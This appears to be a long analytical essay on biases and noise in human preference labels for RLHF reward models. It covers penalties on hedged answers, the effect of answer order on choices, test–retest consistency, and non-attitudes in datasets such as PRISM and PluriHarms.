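Strengtheners did about as badly as hedges against plain text. A general dislike of extra phrases about confidence would explain those two results as well as a dislike of uncertainty would. But strengtheners beat hedges when compared directly, which is evidence for a specific dislike of hedges.

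Annotators may still prefer confident answers even though they don't reward strengtheners, because plain statements already sound confident. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this in a trivia game with an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin. Twenty-five participants saw difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of Marvin's answer, then chose between relying on it and looking up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when it used a strengthener and when it used no expression of confidence. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. An annotator who likes confident answers would therefore have little reason to prefer "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott", and might find the longer version odd. The label counts rule out a reward for added certainty, but they don't show whether people reject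 hedges because they dislike doubt or because they like the confidence of a plain answer.

Like the counts of lists and bold text, these are only correlations, and chatbots may hedge more often when their answers are worse. In another part of the same study, the researchers asked nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express their confidence. They found that 53% of answers with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. If such answers were paired at random, an annotator who cared only about correctness, and flipped a coin when both were right or both were wrong, would choose the answer with the strengthener in about 60% of pairs. That is a wider gap than the one in the preference data. The multiple-choice answers are not the texts in the four datasets, but the calculation shows that annotators could produce the observed penalty without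 paying attention to hedges.

The search method adds some noise. The researchers refined their list until it was over 90% accurate on chatbot answers to multiple-choice questions, and they warn that it may need changes for other kinds of text. In a summary, for instance, "not sure" may describe the doubts of someone in the original story.

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities with phrases taken from chatbot answers. Plain phrasing scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged phrasing would mean that plain phrasing wins more than 99% of the time, although win rates in the labels were within a few points of 50%.

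This result is hard to interpret because, as the paper describes the test, the responses were only openings such as "I think it's", with no city named. A reward model trained on complete answers may give strange scores to such fragments. Later work suggests that the direction of the effect isn't an artefact of the fragments: *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy falls by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contains a hedge. (Vague answers are a separate matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour them more than people do, which a later section discusses.)

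The behavior of trained chatbots is also consistent with annotators penalizing hedges. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without RLHF used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF versions used more strengtheners than hedges. A penalty on hedges could produce this reversal without any reward for strengtheners, because removing enough hedges would leave strengtheners in the majority even if they became no more common.

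### Annotators who could see the right answer

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found no sign that hedges influence human judges. They mainly studied language models as judges, but they also recruited nine people through a university's online community. They prepared 100 answers to factual questions in three versions, one plain, one with a strengthener and one with a hedge. A different group of three people judged each version.

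Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot was right. Accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% for answers with hedges. With 300 judgments in each condition, the 0.3-point difference is one judgment.

Language models did much worse on the same kind of task. Hedges led GPT-4o to accept GPT-4's correct answers 19 percentage points less often and reject its incorrect ones 6.5 points more often. About 84% of the answers were correct, so people with the same bias would have been roughly 15 points less accurate overall. Even a small study should have detected an effect that large.

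The study could easily have missed a smaller penalty for hedging. If the 300 judgments in each condition were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, but with only three judges per condition, the real uncertainty is greater. One careless judge in the plain group could hide a modest penalty. The judges of hedged answers also agreed less with one another, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for plain answers. Hedges may have made some judgments harder even though they barely changed average accuracy. With so few judges, the lower agreement could also come from differences between the groups.

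### Can the tasks explain the conflict?

Judging whether an answer is correct is different from choosing the answer one prefers, since someone can mark "I'm not sure, but it's 53" as correct and still prefer "It's 53". The result from Lee and colleagues is therefore compatible with the small penalty that Zhou and colleagues found in preference labels.

That distinction doesn't reconcile it with the first study, because the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers were also judging correctness. Unlike Lee's judges, though, they had no correct answer in front of them. They were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they reported so few errors that many probably didn't check thoroughly, if at all. Checking every claim in a how-to guide takes far more effort than comparing a name with a reference answer. When people can't easily check an answer, they may judge it by its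 tone instead.

Koo and colleagues' crowd workers, who showed almost no preference for longer answers, also had a reference answer. The results on hedging make it more plausible that having a reference answer makes people less influenced by how an answer is presented. Most preference labelling provides no reference answer, because developers collect preferences largely for tasks with no single correct answer. I therefore expect ordinary annotators to behave more like Hosking's crowd workers than Lee's judges.

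The studies also differ in how they changed the answers. Lee and colleagues inserted a phrase into an otherwise unchanged answer, while the hidden instructions altered whole answers. An experiment could settle the matter by using one set of hedged and plain answers, giving only some annotators the correct answer, and asking about both correctness and preference.

### How people act on hedged answers

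More recent experiments have mostly measured whether people rely on hedged answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided whether to accept an AI system's contributions on successive turns of a task. Hedging only the wrong contributions reduced their acceptance from 59% to 34% and hardly changed acceptance of the correct ones. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, only 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions that it hedged dropped from 87% to 49%, though there were no statistically significant differences overall between this condition and the one without hedges.

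*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges made people's own final answers more accurate, but reduced their confidence in the chatbot's answer and their willingness to act on it. If annotators reward the answer they feel most confident about, they could reject the version that would have helped them more. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes from earlier research that people's reactions to verbal uncertainty depend heavily on how a chatbot phrases it.

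### When a hedge deserves a lower rating

A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct. If it hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a hedged answer has a 28% chance of being correct and an unhedged answer has an 84% chance. The reader then knows which answers to check. If it instead hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, every answer has a 70% chance of being correct, hedged or not. An annotator then has good reason to mark down hedged answers, because the hedges only add words.

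In practice, chatbots' hedges often give the reader little help in deciding what to check. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial chatbots while assigning them different social roles, such as an employee answering a boss. Depending on the chatbot and the role, expressed confidence ranged from tracking correctness nearly perfectly to being higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Chatbots that played a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty, out of deference. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) also cites research that found considerable inconsistency in the words chatbots use to hedge.

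Annotators should sometimes prefer the plain version of an answer even when hedging is useful. The plain version is better when the answer is correct, because a hedge sends the reader to check something that was right, and the hedged version is better when the answer is wrong. If 70% of the answers were correct, an ideal annotator would choose the plain version 70% of the time. That overall penalty for hedging would be appropriate, even though it is much larger than the one in Zhou and colleagues' counts.

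What matters for training is whether the penalty depends on correctness. Let $h$ be the score that a hedge costs on a right answer and $g$ the score that it gains on a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, hedging changes its expected score by

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,h,$$

which is positive when $p < g/(g+h)$. With equal values of $g$ and $h$, training favours hedges on answers that are more likely wrong than right. But if annotators also mark down hedges on wrong answers, $g$ is negative, and a hedge lowers the expected score however doubtful the answer is.

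The label counts don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they can't show whether annotators penalize hedging only when the answer is right. Hosking and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers, though the researchers found fewer there, and annotators who can't tell which answers are wrong can't limit their penalty to hedges on right ones.

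Zhou and colleagues' trivia game shows what readers lose if hedges disappear. In a later version, participants earned a point for relying on a correct response, lost one for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for choosing to look up the answer. Half of Marvin's 50 answers were wrong, so always relying on him would score zero. If he hedged exactly when he was wrong, even someone who knew none of the answers could earn 25 points. Participants who saw such hedges made the right choice 97% of the time, after the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth to remove careless responses.

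The game's results also suggest that false confidence does more lasting harm than needless hedging. After Marvin confidently gave five wrong answers early on, participants made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, where his expressions of confidence were accurate. When he instead hedged on five correct answers, their accuracy recovered to 98%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) asks annotators to judge hedges by how well they guide the reader, and discourages formulaic hedging. Annotators see three answers to the same question from each of two versions of a chatbot, so they can check whether each version's answers agree. A version has more reason to hedge when its answers differ.

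## Does the order in which two answers are shown change the choice?

An answer's position on the screen tells the reader nothing about the answer, whereas a hedge may. Swapping two answers changes none of their words, so if the swap itself changes an annotator's choice, the annotator was not responding to content. Order should therefore be easier to study than length or tone, because researchers don't have to rewrite the answers. But few have tested its effect on people, and those who have report two different measures.

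### Average tilt and swap consistency

The average tilt is how much more often annotators choose one position than the other. Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which they choose the same answer when the positions are swapped. Suppose 20% of annotators always pick the left answer, 20% always pick the right, and 60% judge by content. The first two groups cancel out, so the average tilt is zero, but swap consistency is only 60%.

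Let $F$ be the share of pairs on which an annotator picks the first answer in both orders, and $L$ the share on which she picks the last answer in both. If she can't declare a tie, then

$$\text{swap consistency} = 1 - F - L, \qquad \text{tilt towards the first answer} = F - L.$$

The same workforce could easily include annotators with opposite habits. An annotator in a hurry may settle for the first acceptable answer, while another may favour the answer she read last because she remembers it best. Ghafouri and colleagues treat choices that depend on order as a sign of satisficing, which means giving a response just good enough to complete the task.

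Swap consistency can be low even when position influenced no one. An annotator who chooses by flipping a coin has $F = L = 0.25$ and a swap consistency of 50%. One who picks her favourite 72% of the time, regardless of order, has a swap consistency of about 60%, the same as the group in the example. To tell inconsistency from position bias, a researcher also has to show some pairs twice in the same order.

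### Evidence from human annotators

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5% (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The remaining tasks, about 22%, had no overall winner. The dataset has roughly 9,100 tasks, so the difference of 5.1 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers offer two explanations. Stronger chatbots may have written the second response more often, or annotators may have a recency bias, so that the response they read later makes a stronger impression. The annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This could be because the second responses were better, but annotators scored both responses in the same task, so recency could have affected the scores too.

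Wang and colleagues consider the difference too small to make the labels much less useful, but its size alone can't establish that. If position caused the whole difference, swap consistency could be as high as 95%, but it could also be 60% if many annotators favoured whichever response came first and slightly more favoured whichever came second.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of order directly, with more reassuring results. People compared the answers of 30 chatbots in ten Indian languages. Each chatbot supplied answer A as often as answer B, which guards against the uneven placement that may have affected the Nvidia data. The researchers found no particular bias towards either option. They also repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options swapped, and on average the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of them.

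That figure seems to describe group verdicts, since three annotators judged each comparison and the majority decided. If each annotator independently picked the better answer 86% of the time, the majority would pick it about 95% of the time. After a swap, the majority would reach the same verdict in about 90% of cases, but a single annotator would in only 76%. Individual annotators in the study often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.54.

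Other features of the comparisons also made verdicts less likely to change when the answers were swapped. Annotators could declare a tie, which a swap would not reverse. Many pairs probably had an obvious winner, because the study matched chatbots as strong as GPT-4o against others, such as Llama 2 7B, that performed poorly in every language. But ordinary inconsistency must account for some of the changed verdicts, so the order itself may have altered well under 10% of verdicts.

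Koo and colleagues tested individual workers, using the same judgments as in their length study. Each worker saw both orders of a pair within one batch and couldn't declare a tie. The paper reports a human order bias of 0.20 and calls it the worst performance, apparently meaning the larger of $F$ and $L$. If so, the smaller was between 0 and 0.20, swap consistency was between 60% and 80%, and the tilt was between 0 and 20 points.

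At the lower end of that range, the workers would match the invented group exactly, but they would also match people who ignored position and were just inconsistent. Repeated judgments can vary this much even when the answers aren't swapped. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Koo and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of position bias, though it suggests that Watts and colleagues' 90% is too high for a single annotator's choices on harder pairs.

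Memory can also distort swap tests on people. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating machine translation, did not run a detailed swap test on people because annotators might remember the sentences or their earlier judgments. An annotator who recognises a pair may repeat her earlier choice, which would raise swap consistency. Researchers can avoid this by showing each annotator a pair only once, in random order. That design measures the tilt but can't measure any one person's swap consistency.

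### What randomising the order does

If a developer always shows the new version of a chatbot second, and annotators slightly favour the second answer, the new version gets extra wins because of its position. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each answer alone, so it can't learn that annotators favour second answers. It would instead learn to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the new version's answers, perhaps their longer lists. Randomising the order removes this systematic advantage because each version is then shown second about equally often.

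An even split between the two positions is evidence against position bias only if the order was randomised on the annotator's screen. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith took pairs that people had already judged and randomly labelled the answers A and B. The human choices then split almost exactly evenly between A and B. The random labelling would have produced that split even if every person had originally picked the answer on the left, so it isn't evidence that people lack position bias.

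The AI judges in that study did see the shuffled order, so their choices can show an effect of order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. GPT-5.1's figure is close to the 53.3% for human annotators in the Nvidia data, excluding tasks without a winner. However, the human figure could be due to the second responses being better. Swap consistency also varies widely among newer AI judges. In *mimeo* (2026), which tests AI skills compiled from experts' public work, it ranged from 54% to 88% for Claude Opus 5 and from 60% to 93% for Grok 4.6, depending on the experiment and what they were judging.

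Randomising the order on screen doesn't stop annotators from choosing by position. It turns those choices into noise, which weakens the preferences that the reward model learns. As in the earlier calculation for lists, an answer that wins a share $w$ of the labels gets a score gap with $\sigma(\text{gap}) = w$. Now let a share $q$ of choices depend only on position, and let $p$ be the win rate among the rest. With random order, the answer wins half of the position-driven choices, so

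$$w = (1-q)\,p + \frac{q}{2}.$$

In the invented group, $q$ is 0.4. The learned gaps would then shrink as follows:

| Gap from content alone | Win rate among people who judge content | Win rate in all labels | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 77.2% | 1.22 |

The better answer still gets the higher score in every row. But large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, so the developer cannot correct them all by weakening the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting behaviour. Even if everyone who judged content rejected a dangerous answer, it would still be preferred in 20% of the labels, and the learned gap could not exceed $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

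More labels of the same kind make the estimate of the shrunken gap more precise, but don't restore the original gap. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, randomised the order and found that two random halves of the data gave very similar results, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. This is good evidence that the overall preferences were reproducible, but it doesn't show how many individual choices depended on order, because both halves would contain about the same share of such choices.

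Developers can remove some position-driven choices before training. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generation, randomised the sides and discarded responses from annotators who chose the same side in almost every comparison. That rule would catch the people in the example who always choose left or always choose right, but not someone who relies on position only when she can't decide.

A mild habit of favoring one position is harder to identify from totals than an extreme one. In the aesthetic comparisons used in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), option A's win rate ranged from 52.8% for one annotator to 70.0% for another. Position might explain part of that spread, but so might differences in taste or in how readily each person declared a tie.

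A developer who records the display order can instead estimate the effect of order during training, by adding a constant to the Bradley–Terry formula for the answer shown second. A single constant for all annotators would correct a shared preference for the second answer. In the invented group, the two habits cancel out, so that constant would be zero and each annotator would need a separate one.

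### Are close pairs more exposed?

Position should matter most when annotators see little difference between the answers. Suppose appearing second adds 0.2 to an answer's score in the annotator's mind. If two answers are otherwise equal, moving one from first to second place raises its chance of winning from 45% to 55%. If its score is otherwise 3.0 higher, the same move raises its chance only from about 94% to 96%. Position may also matter more for pairs that are hard to check, because an annotator who can't find the difference in quality chooses much as if there were none.

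The labelling form can make this worse. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Annotators who find no difference still have to choose, and position is an easy tiebreaker. Watts and colleagues' annotators did not have to pick a winner, and when both answers contained made-up claims, they picked one in only 53% of comparisons.

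The Nvidia data give the only hint from human annotators that position affects choices more when two answers are close in quality. Annotators slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, so the second won about 56% of the slight preferences. It won about 52% of the stronger preferences, calculated by subtracting the slight preferences from the totals. This pattern fits a position effect somewhat better than uneven sampling. If stronger chatbots had supplied the second response more often, it should have had at least as large an advantage among the stronger preferences.

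The method of combining labels may have exaggerated the tilt towards one position in close pairs. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar annotations for each task, scored from −3 to 3 with no zero, and rounded their average. They dropped tasks where the three were more than two points apart. A response therefore wins only if all three annotations favour it, because any remaining two-to-one split rounds to zero.

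Suppose three annotators see no difference in content, read the responses in the same order, and each slightly prefer the second with probability 51.9%. The odds of a unanimous verdict for the second response over the first are then

$$\left(\frac{0.519}{0.481}\right)^3 \approx 1.26,$$

which is close to the observed ratio of 18.5 to 14.8. A tilt of about 4 points in individual choices could thus become one of about 11 points in the combined labels. If each annotator had seen the responses in a separately randomised order, their leanings towards the second position would not have favoured the same response, and requiring agreement would not have magnified them in this way.

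I therefore think the order probably matters more when the two answers are close in quality, but the human data don't confirm this. A better test would use repeated comparisons like those of Watts and colleagues, record each annotator's choice separately, and check whether swapping the order changes choices more often for close pairs than for pairs with a clearly better answer. It would also need to repeat some pairs in their original order, since annotators are likely to be less consistent on close pairs even when the order stays the same.

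## Do annotators give the same label when asked again?

Repeating comparisons with the answers in the same positions can show how often annotators contradict themselves. Test–retest agreement is the share of items on which one annotator gives the same label on two occasions. Few preference datasets can be used to calculate it because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

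### A retest of pairwise choices

The most direct evidence is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same chatbot wrote both answers, one with notes about the participant and one without. The ten returning participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called their preferred answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

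Suppose each participant has a usual choice for every pair, and each label independently departs from it with probability $e$. Two labels agree when both follow the usual choice or both depart from it, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.68,$$

which gives $e = 0.20$. One label in five would then contradict the annotator's own usual choice. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the strong preferences and 0.29 for the slight ones.

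With 75 comparisons, the true agreement could plausibly lie between 57% and 78%, which puts $e$ between about 0.13 and 0.31. That range is too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent, when they came from ten people and one careless participant could noticeably lower the total. The gap in agreement between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. This retest is therefore too small to establish that people repeat strong preferences more reliably, though it makes sense that they would.

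The calculation also assumes that $e$ is the same for every pair. If participants had settled views on 36% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, they would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, but on average 32% of their labels would be errors in this sense. The lowest average error rate that could produce 68% agreement is 0.20, provided that every changed label was a reversal.

Some of the changes were probably ties rather than reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". All 75 original labels favoured one answer, so a tie the second time would count as a change. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. At that rate, about 14 of the 24 changed labels would be ties and 10 would be reversals. Excluding those ties, agreement would be about 83%, and $e$ would fall to 0.09. The published counts don't separate ties from reversals, so 0.20 is a rough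 estimate of how often a label differs from the usual choice, with ties counted as different.

The researchers responded to the low agreement by training and testing their reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. This comparison may make the model look closer to the maximum possible accuracy than it is, because a retest compares two noisy labels, while accuracy compares a prediction with only one. If every strong label had the same 15% chance of differing from the usual choice, a model that always predicted the usual choice would be right 85% of the time. The maximum would fall to 73.9% only if participants had settled views on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

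Asking someone ten times could show which of these descriptions is closer to the truth, but asking twice can't. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order of presentation changed. In such a design, someone with $e = 0.20$ would give her usual answer about eight times out of ten. Someone with a settled view would give the same answer all ten times, and someone flipping a coin would give each answer about five times. The researchers warn that unstable answers could leave an AI tool misaligned with the people whose moral judgments it learned from.

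### Similarity ratings repeated within a session

People can look much more consistent on a different task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. They rated overall similarity in one round, then a day later gave separate ratings for similarity of meaning and similarity of form (layout, structure and wording). Each annotator saw three pairs twice in each round, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, which gives 24 repeated ratings each for overall similarity, meaning and form.

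| Similarity rated | Exactly repeated | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

No rating changed by more than one point, but with only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could be as high as about 12%.

Much of the contrast with the memory study comes from how each study counted a change. Going from "A slightly better" to "about the same" is a move of one point on the memory study's scale. That move counts against the 68%, but it would count as consistent under the "within one point" standard. The overall similarity ratings scored 67% on the stricter standard of exact repetition. This is still somewhat better than 68% agreement on which answer won, because two random ratings match less often on a five-point scale than on a choice between two sides.

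The delay was also much shorter than the three days in the memory study. At least 12 items separated a repeat from the original, and both rounds of about 41 items took roughly an hour in total, so an annotator might see a pair again after nine or ten minutes and could easily remember it.

The task probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Annotators rating similarity don't have to decide whether brevity matters more than warmth. They also had written guidelines that defined every point on the scale and gave three worked examples, while participants in the memory study simply judged which answer they would prefer to receive. A fair test would give the same people both tasks, with the same pairs and the same delay. Until someone runs that test, the similarity ratings are weak evidence that preference labels would be equally stable.

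Annotators can disagree with one another and still be consistent individually. When rating meaning, the annotators agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but each usually gave the same rating when asked again. In that case, asking more people would help to estimate the average view, but asking the same people again would add little.

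### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers found unstable answers long before reward models existed. Philip Converse's 1964 study of American public opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. This suggested that many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

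Paul Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* describes people who form a judgment only when someone asks for it. They build it from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, so a different question can produce a different preference. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic had described people who chose option A over option B but gave B the higher numerical value. Such a reversal is hard to explain if people look up a stored ranking.

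Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to preference labels and argue that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. Before deciding how to combine labels, they say, developers should find out whether the labels are preferences at all. They accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable choices, and worry most about ambiguous or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. They distinguish four types of response:

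| Response type | What produced the label | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator assembles a judgment from whatever is salient | Improve the question and interpret the label cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the answer, the task or the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
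| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real value or taste, perhaps not yet settled | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

They also propose four tests, each of which asks an annotator for judgments that ought to match:

- *Temporal consistency* compares her labels for the same item at different times. Low consistency points to non-attitudes.
- *Framing consistency* compares her labels for equivalent items in different words. Low consistency points to constructed preferences.
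- *Order consistency* is the swap consistency of the previous section. Low consistency points to careless work.
- *Cross-item consistency* compares her judgments of different items that involve the same value. Low consistency suggests that she has no position on it, or one that is still unsettled.

For pairwise choices, low agreement in the temporal test is not conclusive evidence of non-attitudes. The researchers treat agreement near 50% as a sign that an annotator is probably producing them. But someone who finds two answers equally good and has no tie option will also agree with herself about half the time. She may have a stable opinion that either answer would do. It would be a mistake to treat this as having no opinion, though excluding the label might still be sensible. A tie option would reveal the difference with less effort than repeated questions.

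### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains scores that people gave to chatbot replies in conversation, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful it would be for a chatbot to help with a request. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same annotator had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

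The researchers matched the prompts but not the replies, so the PRISM figure doesn't measure how often annotators contradict themselves. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different replies, and one may have deserved a higher score.

An appendix reports that, at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of pairs in a much larger pool are inconsistent. The rate stays between 54.0% and 55.0% whether the threshold admits loosely related prompts or only identical ones. If differences between prompts caused many of the inconsistencies, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. Differences between the replies are a more likely explanation.

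The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same, which are much better evidence of inconsistency. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" after the prompt "Hello". Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find).

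They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, an annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. This counts as a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply as balanced or as evasive. In one of the artefacts, an annotator scored a reply that only repeated the user's prompt at 47 and then 1, probably because they had not read it properly the first time.

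These proportions don't measure how common each type is in RLHF data. The researchers selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, and the paper doesn't report how many identical replies received similar scores. The 44 cases would be half of all repeated replies if there were 88, but only 5% if there were 880. One person can also contribute several cases. For example, the three scores for "Hi there!" form three pairs, which may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

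The conversation before a reply may also explain some of the changes. The researchers' filters don't require the preceding messages to match, and "You're welcome!" may deserve a different score after useful advice than after bad advice.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. One of their criteria for a non-attitude is that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and they judged that greetings meet it. Their finding that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from their definition. They acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a highly unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

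An annotator's scores can change without changing which response she prefers. She might score A at 80 and B at 60 today, then 60 and 40 next week because she has become a harsher marker. Both scores have moved by 20 points and count as inconsistent, yet she prefers A both times. The person who scored "Hi there!" at 10 and at 100 might well choose it over an irrelevant reply every time. A choice can also reverse when two close scores each move five points in opposite directions, which is too little to reach the 15-point threshold. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often pairwise labels would flip, and the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found are a further reason not to infer choices from scores.

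### Similar requests in PluriHarms

PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers considered only three pairs equivalent and judged one request more harmful than the other in the remaining four. For example, a request for a graphic account of children abusing a cat over several days should receive a higher harm rating than a milder version.

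The 35.7% figure counts a large gap between the two ratings as inconsistent in all seven pairs, including the four in which the researchers expected one. Based on the percentages in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from annotators who rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as they should have. (The main text defines the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the average ratings.) In another 31 observations, or 7.9% of those for these four pairs, annotators rated the more harmful request more than 15 points *lower*. One annotator gave the milder cat story 100 and the graphic one 6.

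The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Overall, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart, but the rate varied widely:

| Topic | Average ratings of the two wordings | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

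The average rating for the app hardly changed, so the people who rated the first wording higher roughly balanced those who rated it lower. Averaging over many annotators would remove most of that variation. The ratings for the reactor shifted in a common direction, and averaging would not remove that shift.

One researcher judged the prompts equivalent, and these differences are mistakes only if that judgment is right. One version of the app question asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" and omits that assurance. Elsewhere, the researchers accept a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason to rate a request about self-injury as less harmful. By the same standard, an annotator could reasonably rate the two app questions differently.

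The reactor prompts are closer in meaning, since both ask how to manipulate boron levels while defeating safety systems. One annotator rated them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend. But an annotator who knows little about reactors might think "maximize reactor power output" is an ordinary engineering goal. Her rating would then reflect a misunderstanding of the request, and a short explanation might correct it better than asking her again.

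The researchers also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of equivalent harm prompts. About 13% of them, which would be two people, had a gap of 15 points or more on at least one pair. This is too little evidence to change the overall conclusion much.

### What happens after filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators into two halves by consistency. The more consistent half rated the prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average, and across annotators, inconsistency and harm ratings had a correlation of −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. When they removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

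The measure behind these results involves no repeated judgments. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of her ratings drawn at random}}.$$

An annotator who gives similar ratings to everything within a theme gets a low ratio. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and an annotator who notices these differences gets a higher ratio.

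Suppose two invented annotators both rate five harmless prompts at 5. For five prompts about child harm, the first gives ratings of 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, and the second gives 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Their ratios for that theme are about 0.01 and 0.40, and the second annotator's ratings are 12 points lower on average across all ten prompts. Both might repeat every rating exactly if asked again, but the measure would still rate the second as far more inconsistent, even though she only distinguished between degrees of harm.

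The example also shows how strictness can automatically lower the ratio. The scale stops at 100, so someone who considers a whole theme very harmful has little room to vary her ratings. The correlation of −0.65 may therefore be partly an artifact of the measure. Removing annotators with high ratios would then favor stricter annotators, and perhaps those who distinguish less between items, whether or not it removed any noise.

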